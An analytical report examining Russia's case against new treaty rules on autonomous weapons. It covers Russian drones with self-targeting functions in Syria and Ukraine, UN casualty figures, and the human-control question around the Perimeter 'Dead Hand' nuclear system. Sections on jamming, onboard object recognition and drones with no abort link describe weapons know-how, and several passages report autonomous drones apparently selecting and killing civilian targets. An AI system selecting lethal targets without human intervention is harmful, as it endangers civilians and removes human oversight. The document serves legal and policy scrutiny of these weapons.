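In June 2026 Russia supported its fourth premise by citing benefits listed in a report by the Secretary-General, such as better awareness of where civilians are and fewer human errors. The premise may be true of some weapons, though Mako argues that Russia's AI-assisted drones have made civilians in Ukraine less safe.

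An accurate weapon can still hit something that is no longer a military target. If soldiers borrow a bus, a missile can hit exactly the bus its software chose, but an hour after the soldiers got off.

Russia also names speed as the main advantage of AI. But the Red Cross points out that the duty to take precautions may require an army to choose a slower weapon over an autonomous system that strikes too quickly for anyone to intervene, if using the slower one is feasible and would let a person prevent civilian deaths.

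If autonomous weapons proved more accurate than soldiers in every situation, a total ban might lead to more civilian deaths. That would be a good reason to reject a total ban, but it would not show that existing law is enough. The Red Cross proposes banning only systems that have unpredictable effects or target people, and limiting the rest. A highly accurate system for shooting down missiles could stay in service under those rules.

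### The Martens Clause

The fifth premise concerns the Martens Clause, under which people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and professor of law in St Petersburg, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would fail both tests, because a machine has no compassion and because much of the public finds delegating killing to machines abhorrent. Russia replies that neither humanity nor conscience can be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for a ban. According to the PIR Center, Russia also holds that the clause can only be used to assess human behaviour, including decisions about programming and use, since nobody can demand humanity from a machine.

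Russia has a good case on the narrow legal point. Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause creates obligations of its own or only helps to interpret other rules. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the clause's continuing applicability was "not to be doubted", but did not use it to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. Russia had told the court that later treaties had made the clause redundant. According to Mako, Russia now counts the clause among the existing rules that it says make a new treaty unnecessary.

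The PIR Center's point about machines is weaker, because deciding to let software choose whom to kill is itself human behaviour. The clause can therefore be used to assess that decision even on Russia's reading.

The words "sole" and "sufficient" also make the premise easier to defend but less useful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) builds most of its case on humanitarian law and leaves the Martens Clause out of its main legal analysis. States can also ban a weapon by treaty simply because they find it repugnant, without any legal obligation to do so. Russia led such an effort in 1868, when Tsar Alexander II's government convened the conference that produced the St Petersburg Declaration. In it, states renounced small exploding bullets as contrary to the laws of humanity. The ICRC counts the declaration among the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament.

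### Waiting for a definition

Russia's argument about timing has changed somewhat. In 2017 it told the expert group that the main problem was a "lack of working samples", as Defense One (2017) reported. By June 2026 it was asking for a "consensual 'basic language'" first, including a definition of AI.

Negotiators often settle definitions while drafting the rules, because they can't know how broad a term should be until they know what rule will use it. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians. They did not agree on which munitions those were until May 2008, when they adopted the treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has worked for decades without defining where space begins.

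Russia anticipated the appeal to precedent in its 2017 statement, which Thubron quotes in part in *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*. It acknowledged earlier preventive bans but replied that autonomous weapons are a much broader and more complex class. This is a reasonable worry, as China's and Russia's own definitions show how a few words can change which weapons are covered. It is a reason to negotiate the definition carefully, and the expert group had a draft description to work from, which the ICRC called "workable and principled" in August 2026.

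The sixth premise is partly self-fulfilling because the consensus rule lets Russia block any definition and then cite the lack of one. That doesn't prove bad faith, since Russia has been offering its own definition since 2019.

The sixth premise is also hard to reconcile with the fourth, because Russia says these weapons are too poorly understood for a treaty but is already sure that they can outperform human operators. This objection does not apply to the first premise, since a rule that covers all weapons does not require a definition of any one of them.

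### What follows if the premises are true

Only the first premise is directly about whether existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and it shows that the law does. Reviews and criminal responsibility could help show that the law is enough, but only if they work in practice, and Russia offers little evidence that they do. The other three premises are objections to particular bans or to acting now.

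Russia's position is also awkward whether a proposed treaty restates existing law or adds to it. A treaty that only restated the law would place little extra burden on a law-abiding state and might settle some disagreements. To oppose a treaty that went further, Russia would have to explain why the additional rules were bad. The Red Cross calls for new rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

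The PIR Center argues that a special treaty would fragment humanitarian law and divide weapons artificially into good and bad. The risk is real, but a clause stating that all other rules continue to apply would reduce it. Russia's more serious argument is that states should faithfully carry out the law they already have. Another treaty is indeed unlikely to stop a government that deliberately attacks civilians. But existing treaties are arguably just as unlikely to stop it, and Russia does not regard them as useless.

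### How much other states share

Mako groups Russia with the United States and a few other "traditionalists", who hold that the law binds people and states, that national reviews are the proper safeguard, and that the talks should stay in the CCW. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, the United States largely wants individual states to impose controls in line with humanitarian law.

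But Washington has been more willing than Moscow to write down what the law requires, even though it also considers existing law sufficient. In 2024 it joined nine other states, including Britain, Japan and Australia, in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons based on humanitarian law.

According to the PIR Center, India has opposed a binding instrument and a universal review procedure, and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Israel has given the expert group examples of how autonomy can help armies comply with the law, and Bot Mutiny lists it among the opponents of a negotiating timetable in 2026. The PIR Center attributes most of these views to China too, which is misleading on at least two points. China has proposed a treaty for weapons with its five characteristics, and it argued in 2016 that national reviews would not solve the problem.

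### Great-power identity and military interest

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, has tried to explain Russia's stance through its leaders' view of their country. Nadibaidze interpreted how Russia discussed international rules, human control and technology in its written papers and recorded statements at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022.

Throughout the material, Nadibaidze finds the ideas that the world has several centres of power, including Russia, and that Russia must take part in world affairs as the equal of the other great powers. They appear in Russia's warnings that a group of states might sort weapons into good and bad to suit themselves, and in its insistence that each state define human control. The consensus rule also matters to Russia because it provides a veto in Geneva, which confirms Russia's rank as its Security Council veto does. Nadibaidze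 argues that identity guides the policy and makes it thinkable, but does not claim that it causes the policy in any simple way.

The usual explanation for Russia's position is military interest. Russia wants to catch up with the United States and China in military AI, has a long border to guard, and has an arms industry that lobbies against restrictions. Nadibaidze accepts that these things matter but finds the position puzzling, because if Russia is behind, it should welcome a treaty that holds its rivals back.

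Military interests could explain Russia's opposition to a new treaty even if it trails its rivals in AI. A state that is behind gains from a treaty only if its rivals obey it, and compliance would be very hard to verify. Russia may also value cheap autonomous drones more than its rivals do. The United States, India and Israel reach similar conclusions without sharing Russia's history, which suggests that having a large military programme matters more than any one country's self-image.

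Identity better explains why Russia resists even mild measures. Russia has opposed a non-binding code of conduct that would have constrained its armed forces little, though it may also have feared that a code would become a treaty. The June 2026 paper, written four years after the period Nadibaidze studied, closely fits this pattern. In it, Russia accused a group of countries of promoting standards that would leave those countries free while constraining technology in "undesirable" states. Such language is still weak evidence of motive, since a government that cared only about its weapons would also have good reason to talk about equality.

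Nadibaidze suggests that campaigners might have more success with Russia by talking less about humanity and more about security risks, including hacking, malfunctions and accidental escalation. The 2026 paper gives this idea mixed support. Russia rejected the terms, such as reliability, that other states usually use to discuss malfunctions, but it did propose transparency and confidence-building measures as topics for further talks.

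## Russian weapons with autonomous functions in Syria and Ukraine

Russia tells other governments that people can control autonomous weapons through testing, limits on the weapons' targets and area of operation, and the ability to intervene. Its forces have used weapons with autonomous functions in Syria and Ukraine, so we can compare its conduct with those standards. The evidence varies in reliability. Much of it comes from Ukrainian officials, who can examine the wreckage but are at war with Russia, and some comes from Russian manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in promoting their drones.

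Reports about "AI drones" also tend to mix up three functions:

- *Navigation*: the drone finds its way to an area without a pilot or satellite signals.
- *Terminal guidance*: a human picks the target, and the drone steers itself into it during the last seconds.
- *Target selection*: the drone looks for something to attack and picks it.

Only target selection makes a drone an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The same camera and small computer can run all three functions, so finding a computer in the wreckage doesn't show which ones the drone performed.

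### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun and missiles. Operators drive it and fire its weapons by radio. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reported that in April 2018 A.P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how the robot had performed in combat trials.

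Operators of Russia's Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble*. Among low buildings, the radio link worked reliably over only 300 to 500 metres, when it should have reached about 2,800. Press accounts of a talk about the robot added that its sensors could make out targets only up to about two kilometres away.

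The Uran-9 ground robot probably did very little without an operator's control. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) quotes what it describes as an internal report by the arms company BAE Systems, which found that the robot had "limited autonomous capabilities" when the signal failed. If it simply stood still without a signal, it would have been useless to the army but not very dangerous to civilians.

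This is better evidence than most, because a Defence Ministry researcher had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures of a Russian robot. Where the robot was tested is less certain. In SOFREP's *Russia claims its unmanned drone tank has seen combat in Syria*, Bendett said that tests in Syria should have attracted a lot of attention, but nobody outside seemed to have noticed them. The trials may therefore have taken place far from any fighting.

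Testing exposed weak control before the army relied on the weapon, as Russia says it should. It's less clear what the army did with the results. In January 2019 the head of the manufacturer, Kalashnikov, said that the military had accepted the robot into service (Military Periscope, 2019). But in October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov said that it would enter service during 2022, and that large-scale tests would determine how many to buy (Janes, 2021). The army seems to have been more cautious than the company.

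Russian designers were also working on electronics to make the Uran-9 more autonomous so that its operators could stay further from the fighting, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank. A weak radio link can thus be a reason to make a vehicle less dependent on its operator.

By 2021, Russian media had reported that the army had also tried two small loitering munitions, the KUB and the Lancet, in Syria. Those reports did not establish that either one picked its own targets.

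### Guidance after a human choice

Photographs of a crashed KUB in Kyiv in March 2022 led some commentators to ask whether Russia had used an autonomous weapon, because the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, had advertised software that recognizes objects in flight. But according to the company, an operator enters the target's coordinates or takes them from an image, and nobody has shown that a KUB selected a target any other way.

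More is known about the Lancet. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It describes a typical attack in which a reconnaissance drone films the area, and people at a ground station pick a target and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. During the final approach, the operator can switch on a feature that one Lancet operator called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS connects the name with IRRA, software that ZALA Aero sells for civilian drones that inspect energy facilities and look for fires.

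The Lancet's guidance has had problems. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a January 2024 video in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russian claims about the Lancet's successes also need checking. ZALA Aero credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the available footage looked as if a human had steered the Lancet to the end.

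The Molniya, a foam and plywood drone, has made terminal guidance cheap. Volunteers designed it in garages, and the first version reportedly cost about $300. The state then paid for mass production. An operator locks onto a target, and the software follows that patch of contrast in the camera image, even if the radio link fails. The software does not identify whether the patch is a tank or a bus. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet.

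With this kind of guidance, a person has seen the target shortly before the drone hits it. Nobody can call off a jammed drone in the last seconds, but the loss of control is not much greater than with an artillery shell. It is worse if the lock jumps to another object, because the drone then hits something nobody chose, such as the debris the Lancet hit, which could have been a house.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

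A jammer drowns out the operator's commands with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken roughly with the square of the distance. If a drone is 15 kilometres from its operator and 200 metres from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, the jammer is 75 times closer, so its signal is about 75² ≈ 5,600 times stronger at the drone. Control therefore tends to fail when the drone is about to strike, which is why armies first automated the last seconds of flight.

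Jamming satellite navigation creates a similar incentive to let the drone navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Once the drone can find the area and steer into a target by itself, the radio link is useful mainly for letting a human choose the target. If software makes that choice too, the army can remove the radio, which leaves the enemy no control signal to jam but also means that nobody can order the drone to abort.

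*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes battlefield incentives that push both sides toward autonomy. One is jamming. Another is that each army hunts the other's drone pilots, and drones that fly without pilots don't put them at risk.

Armies can also counter jamming and keep a human operator by using drones that unspool a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and commands, and radio jammers can't affect it. The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides turned to these drones after having trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. But the cable adds weight and limits range, and each drone needs its own operator, so jamming still makes autonomous weapons attractive for long flights and large attacks.

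### The V2U

The V2U, a catapult-launched munition with a warhead of about three kilograms, is the Russian weapon most likely to have selected its own targets in regular combat use. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published details of the drone in June 2025 and said its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

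Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) explains that a pilot could also fly early V2Us manually over the mobile phone network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. The V2U's first known combat use was in February 2025. By mid-May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered drones.

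The best evidence of autonomy comes from V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025. CSIS reports that they had no modem or other external communications, whereas those recovered in June and July had modems. The later drones carried a camera, an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and, reportedly, a version of YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds objects in images. A drone without communications could still fly to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles do, but if it hits a vehicle that arrived after launch, its software must have selected that vehicle. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, and that degree of confidence seems right.

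It is less certain that V2Us chose their own target when seven of them attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS presents this as a case in which the group left its planned mission and chose the target itself. But Ukraine did not find V2Us without modems until months later, so people may have been steering at least some of the drones. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database that classifies news stories about AI incidents, lists press reports of injuries at a market but adds no forensic evidence.

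If the drones did choose their targets, the software may have mistaken civilian cars for military ones, or its makers may have programmed it to attack ordinary cars because soldiers on both sides drive them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* distinguishes armoured vehicles and howitzers, which are distinctive and fairly easy to recognize, from soldiers' cars, which look like any others until someone in uniform gets in. A drone that can attack cars will therefore have difficulty distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones.

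CSIS also infers that the drones recognize one another by coloured markings on their wings, and says that it can't confirm this.

### Geran drones and the Monokhrom missile

The Geran family is based on the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that normally flies to coordinates set before launch. A human chooses where it will hit, but nobody supervises the flight.

Several reported upgrades affect only navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Gerans can navigate using stored images of the terrain. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Reportedly Starts Using New Geran-5 Drone With Cruise Missile-Style Navigation* describes a similar system on a newer model, whose use Ukrainians first reported on 27 September. American Tomahawk missiles navigated in much the same way in the 1980s.

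Other upgrades would let the drone select a target. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia has begun to fit Geran-2s with passive radar seekers to find and hit air defences. A Geran that homes in on whatever radar it detects would resemble Israel's Harpy. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov went further in 2025, claiming that a version called the MS001 identifies targets and picks the most valuable one without external commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. This is one officer's description of an enemy weapon, and the presence of an Nvidia computer on board doesn't prove that the drone can do this.

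HUR found the same type of computer in the Monokhrom, a new cruise missile, but said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. In November 2026 the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, published a study with the news site AIN that traces Russian patents for recognizing military vehicles automatically. Patents show what engineers were trying to build, which may differ from what a missile does.

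Some advertised Russian systems seem never to have been fielded. In 2021 the company Kronshtadt presented the Grom, a large drone meant to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia had fielded such swarms, and Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to could not confirm any. Wrecks of another Kronshtadt drone, the Orion, lacked the computers that onboard AI typically needs.

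### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators believe that no human was guiding it (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, *The New York Times*). They think operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank.

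Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found Nvidia computers inside them. The data on one was not encrypted, so they could see pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the software had been trained to attack.

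The evidence in this case is stronger than in the market attack because several kinds of evidence agree, and the code directly concerns target selection. But Ukrainian officials or experts supplied nearly all of it. The reporters photographed computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed which model they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians.

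The software's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to steer around a building on its way to the target. It might have killed more people if it had reached a propane tank. Humans had already chosen the petrol station. An army may lawfully attack a petrol station only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the attack is proportionate. The public accounts include no explanation of what that advantage would have been.

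### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has used similar weapons, perhaps before Russia did. In 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told *New Scientist* (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*). Piloted drones later showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, months before the V2U's first known use, but treats the report as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy had a product to promote and was speaking at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, though people don't usually invent such claims about their own side.

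The former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has also said that Ukraine is testing drones that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. Most Ukrainian systems are less autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that helps with recognition, tracking and the last part of the flight, and notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon. Russia is not unusual in building these weapons, but it has told other states in some detail how people should control them.

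### Russia's measures applied to its weapons

The table compares four cases with the measures on Russia's own list that outsiders can check at all.

| Weapon | Intervention after launch | Limits on targets | Limits on area | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 | By radio, with gaps of up to 1.5 hours | Operator picks each target | Short radio range | Trials exposed the failures |
| Molniya with lock-on | Until the link fails | Operator picks each target | Operator picks the place | Battlefield use before mass production |
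| V2U without a modem | None visible | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently continues in combat |
| Self-targeting Molniya | None visible | Apparently propane tanks and similar objects | One petrol station | Apparently in attacks on a city |

The newest weapons fall furthest short on intervention, because a drone with no antenna or modem can't receive an order to stop. A timer might still end its search, although no public account mentions one. Russia's June 2026 paper no longer said that control systems "should provide for" intervention, roughly seven months after Ukraine began recovering V2Us without modems. There is no evidence that these drones led to the change, but the later wording fits Russia's newer weapons better.

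A limit on area helps civilians only if the people who set it are trying to avoid harming them. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a tight limit on area, and apparently on targets too, but those limits protected nobody because the army had set them around a place where civilians buy fuel.

Testing raises a similar problem. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Beskrestnov thought that the V2U flights were helping to train its software. Testing is supposed to find errors before they kill anyone, even if a city under attack offers "real operating conditions". Each test flight with a live warhead is also an attack and must itself be lawful.

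Russia does not seem to have explained publicly how the V2U or the self-targeting Molniya works. *West Lags Behind Russia's Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says Defence Minister Andrei Belousov has praised the efficiency of the army's new AI-powered unmanned units, but this does not show how much control humans have over them. The army launches dozens of V2Us a day, but the V2U is not a lethal autonomous weapon under Russia's 2019 definition, which excludes munitions and drones. Russian diplomats can therefore say that no such weapons exist.

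### What the casualty figures can show

United Nations monitors count civilian casualties by type of weapon. Their short-range drone category consists mostly of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera.

| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
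| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |

The annual figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), and the half-yearly figures from The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). The combined number of people killed and injured rose by 120 per cent in 2025, and by about 65 per cent from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. July 2026 was the worst month for such casualties since the full-scale invasion began, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

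Civilian casualties stayed high in the autumn. The mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) counts 372 killed and 1,981 injured by all weapons that month, almost double the number a year earlier.

Not all of these people were victims of Russian attacks. The 2025 total includes people in occupied areas, such as a woman killed by a drone in Horlivka that December. According to an earlier UN bulletin, short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that 89 per cent of those casualties came from Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory.

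The figures are of very little use for assessing autonomy, because the monitors do not sort drones by whether a person or the drone picked the target. They also don't show how often drones miss. If an army launches three times as many drones and civilian casualties double, each drone harms fewer civilians on average, even though more civilians are harmed overall. Testing Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than human operators would require comparing civilians hit per strike by piloted and self-targeting drones in similar places, and nobody has published such a comparison.

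### Human control and unlawful attacks

The UN bulletin shows that operators attacked civilians on purpose. It documents attacks on people who were driving private cars, cycling or walking outdoors, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. Danielle Bell, the mission's head, said in its *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that many displaced people describe "feeling hunted" while shopping for food or walking their dogs.

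In an April 2026 Lieber Institute article, Mako points out that fibre-optic drones offer the "timely intervention and deactivation" that Russia recommends in Geneva, because the operator sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away without interference from jamming. Yet Russian forces have used these drones in what people call a "human safari". Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons are more likely to weaken compliance with humanitarian law than to strengthen it, particularly without international governance and standards of meaningful human control.

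The argument is effective against Russia's claim that other states can leave control to its national procedures, because those procedures have either failed to stop the attacks or were never meant to. It is weaker as an argument about AI, since a fibre-optic drone with a pilot is hardly autonomous and the 2025 casualty figures Mako cites cover short-range drones of every kind, from both sides. The example also weakens the case for Mako's remedy, because a pilot who watches a cyclist on a clear screen and then kills them has as much control over the weapon as any treaty could require.

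Some of the article is also out of date. Mako wrote that the human commander still made the final decisions to attack, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's reporting on the V2U and with the later strike in Zaporizhzhia. Mako also considered Ukraine's use of AI more restrained, but the report of the "Terminator" test came out two months later.

Moscow denies that it deliberately targets civilians. Its claim that machines avoid human failings is partly true here, since a drone that recognizes only tanks will not chase a cyclist. But the army decides what the software recognizes, and engineers can train a drone to find bicycles if commanders want to attack cyclists.

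Human control is still worth having, even though it doesn't guarantee lawful attacks, because an operator who wants to obey the law has a chance to notice the queue for water or the bus. It also gives investigators evidence about operators who ignore the law. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity, based partly on videos the drones had recorded. Footage of a pilot following someone down a street is strong evidence of intent. After a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, prosecutors would have to rely on the programmed route, the list of objects the software had learned to attack, and the orders of whoever approved them.

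## Russia, human control and nuclear weapons

Russia tells other states that a commander can control a weapon by planning its mission, without approving each strike. Its nuclear doctrine is stricter, because it reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. But the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if the country's leaders were killed, and Russia is now testing a nuclear torpedo that could travel for days with nobody on board.

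### Who may order nuclear use

President Vladimir Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Defence Ministry plans and carries out the military side through the General Staff. Command over nuclear use is centralized, including for weapons Russia keeps abroad.

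Under Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state" before Russia might respond with nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

Two of the doctrine's five conditions for nuclear use depend on "reliable data" from sensors. One is the launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies. The other is a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that then cross Russia's border. The doctrine doesn't define "reliable" or require a person to check the data.

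Outside researchers and retired officers have pieced together how an order would travel after a warning of attack:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. The warning reaches the General Staff and activates three communications briefcases, which aides carry for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
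3. The president gives permission to launch.
4. The General Staff turns the permission into coded orders. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes a centre for strategic nuclear forces, inside the national defence command centre, that manages this work.
5. The orders go out to missile forces, submarines and bombers, whose crews check the codes and launch.

Early Soviet arrangements relied more on the crews. Podvig (2025) explains that once specialists had fitted a warhead to a missile in its silo, the crew took custody of the armed weapon. The launch order would have come over the general military communications system. The Soviet Union later built dedicated networks and codes, and made it possible to launch some missiles remotely, without their crews.

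A missile launched from a submarine near Europe could hit Moscow in perhaps ten to fifteen minutes and kill everyone who carries one of the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch. Russia's nuclear doctrine calls for forces that can inflict unacceptable damage "under any circumstances", but does not specify who would give the order if the president were dead.

### How Perimeter works

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, went on duty in 1985. Its designers meant it to pass on a launch order even if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. Accounts differ in detail but mostly agree on the sequence:

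1. *Activation.* In a crisis, senior officials switch the system on. In peacetime it cannot order a launch.
2. *Detecting explosions.* Sensors on the ground look for signs of nuclear explosions. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a history in a student journal, lists seismic shocks, light and a sudden rise in air pressure.
3. *Checking communications.* The system tests whether it can still reach the top military command. If it can, the leaders are presumably alive and can decide for themselves.
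4. *The duty crew.* If the sensors indicate an attack and the links are dead, authority passes to officers in a deep bunker. Beudot gives their number as three.
5. *Command rockets.* Special rockets climb about 30 miles and broadcast launch codes to the missiles that have survived. The missiles can then launch even if their own crews are dead.

The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes a 1993 *New York Times* story in which the sequence has no fourth step. In that version, once the system detects an attack on Moscow and a break in communications, the system itself sends low-frequency signals to the rockets through underground antennas.

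The rockets are the least controversial part. The United States had a similar system during the Cold War, in which missiles carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would have broadcast an order given by a human. In November 1984 the Soviet military tested its version by launching a command rocket, whose signal launched an intercontinental missile from another site. The test showed that the relay worked, but not who or what would trigger it in a war.

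### Whether a person still has to decide

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, brought Perimeter to Western attention in 1993. Blair (2014) described it as an apparatus that "automated retaliation". American presidents had given some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. In Blair's account, the Soviet leadership chose automation instead because it wanted to control everything from the top and so found such delegation abhorrent.

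Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, disagreed about the automation. In a 1994 article for the *New York Times*, he described the duty crew as the machine's "safety catch". The journalist David Hoffman reached a similar conclusion in *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews and Soviet papers. In his account, the officers check whether the leadership has given advance permission, whether contact with it is lost, and whether nuclear weapons have exploded. They launch the command rockets only if all three conditions are met. Hoffman writes that Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet weapons designer, likewise told an American interviewer that he had worked on such a design and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had turned it down.

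Part of the disagreement is about the word "automatic". Sensors, communications checks, command rockets and missile launches could all work without people while one officer still had to press a button, in which case Blair's phrase would describe most of the system correctly. If no officer had to press anything, Yarynich was wrong about a system close to his own work.

The evidence favours the view that the system required a human decision. Yarynich had inside knowledge of it, and the story of the rejected design explains why rumours of a fully automatic machine persisted. Yarynich and Surikov might have wanted to make Soviet command look responsible, but then they would probably not have admitted that colleagues had designed a doomsday machine. The main difficulty, which Blair raises, is that the system let a crew start a nuclear war without the leadership, and Soviet leaders disliked delegating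 that kind of authority. They may have accepted it because the crew would have that authority only after they were dead.

The officers would still have a poor basis for a decision. In September 1983, two years before Perimeter went on duty, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles and ground radars had detected nothing. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, a book extract by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, credits this "particular human" with making all the difference. Perimeter's crew would have less information, because by the time they had authority they would have lost contact with the people most able to correct a false alarm. Under their instructions, that silence would count as evidence of an attack.

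A president who activates Perimeter also decides in advance, much like the colonel who sends a drone to search a rectangular area for two hours. Under Russia's general view of human control, the activation might count as the president's decision, and the crew would only confirm that its conditions had been met. The doctrine does not mention Perimeter or this reading.

Russian officers say the system still exists. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with President Donald Trump. None of them explained what the crew now does or whether newer software interprets the sensor data, so the evidence that a human makes the decision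 applies only to the Soviet design.

### Time to wait, and the danger of false alarms

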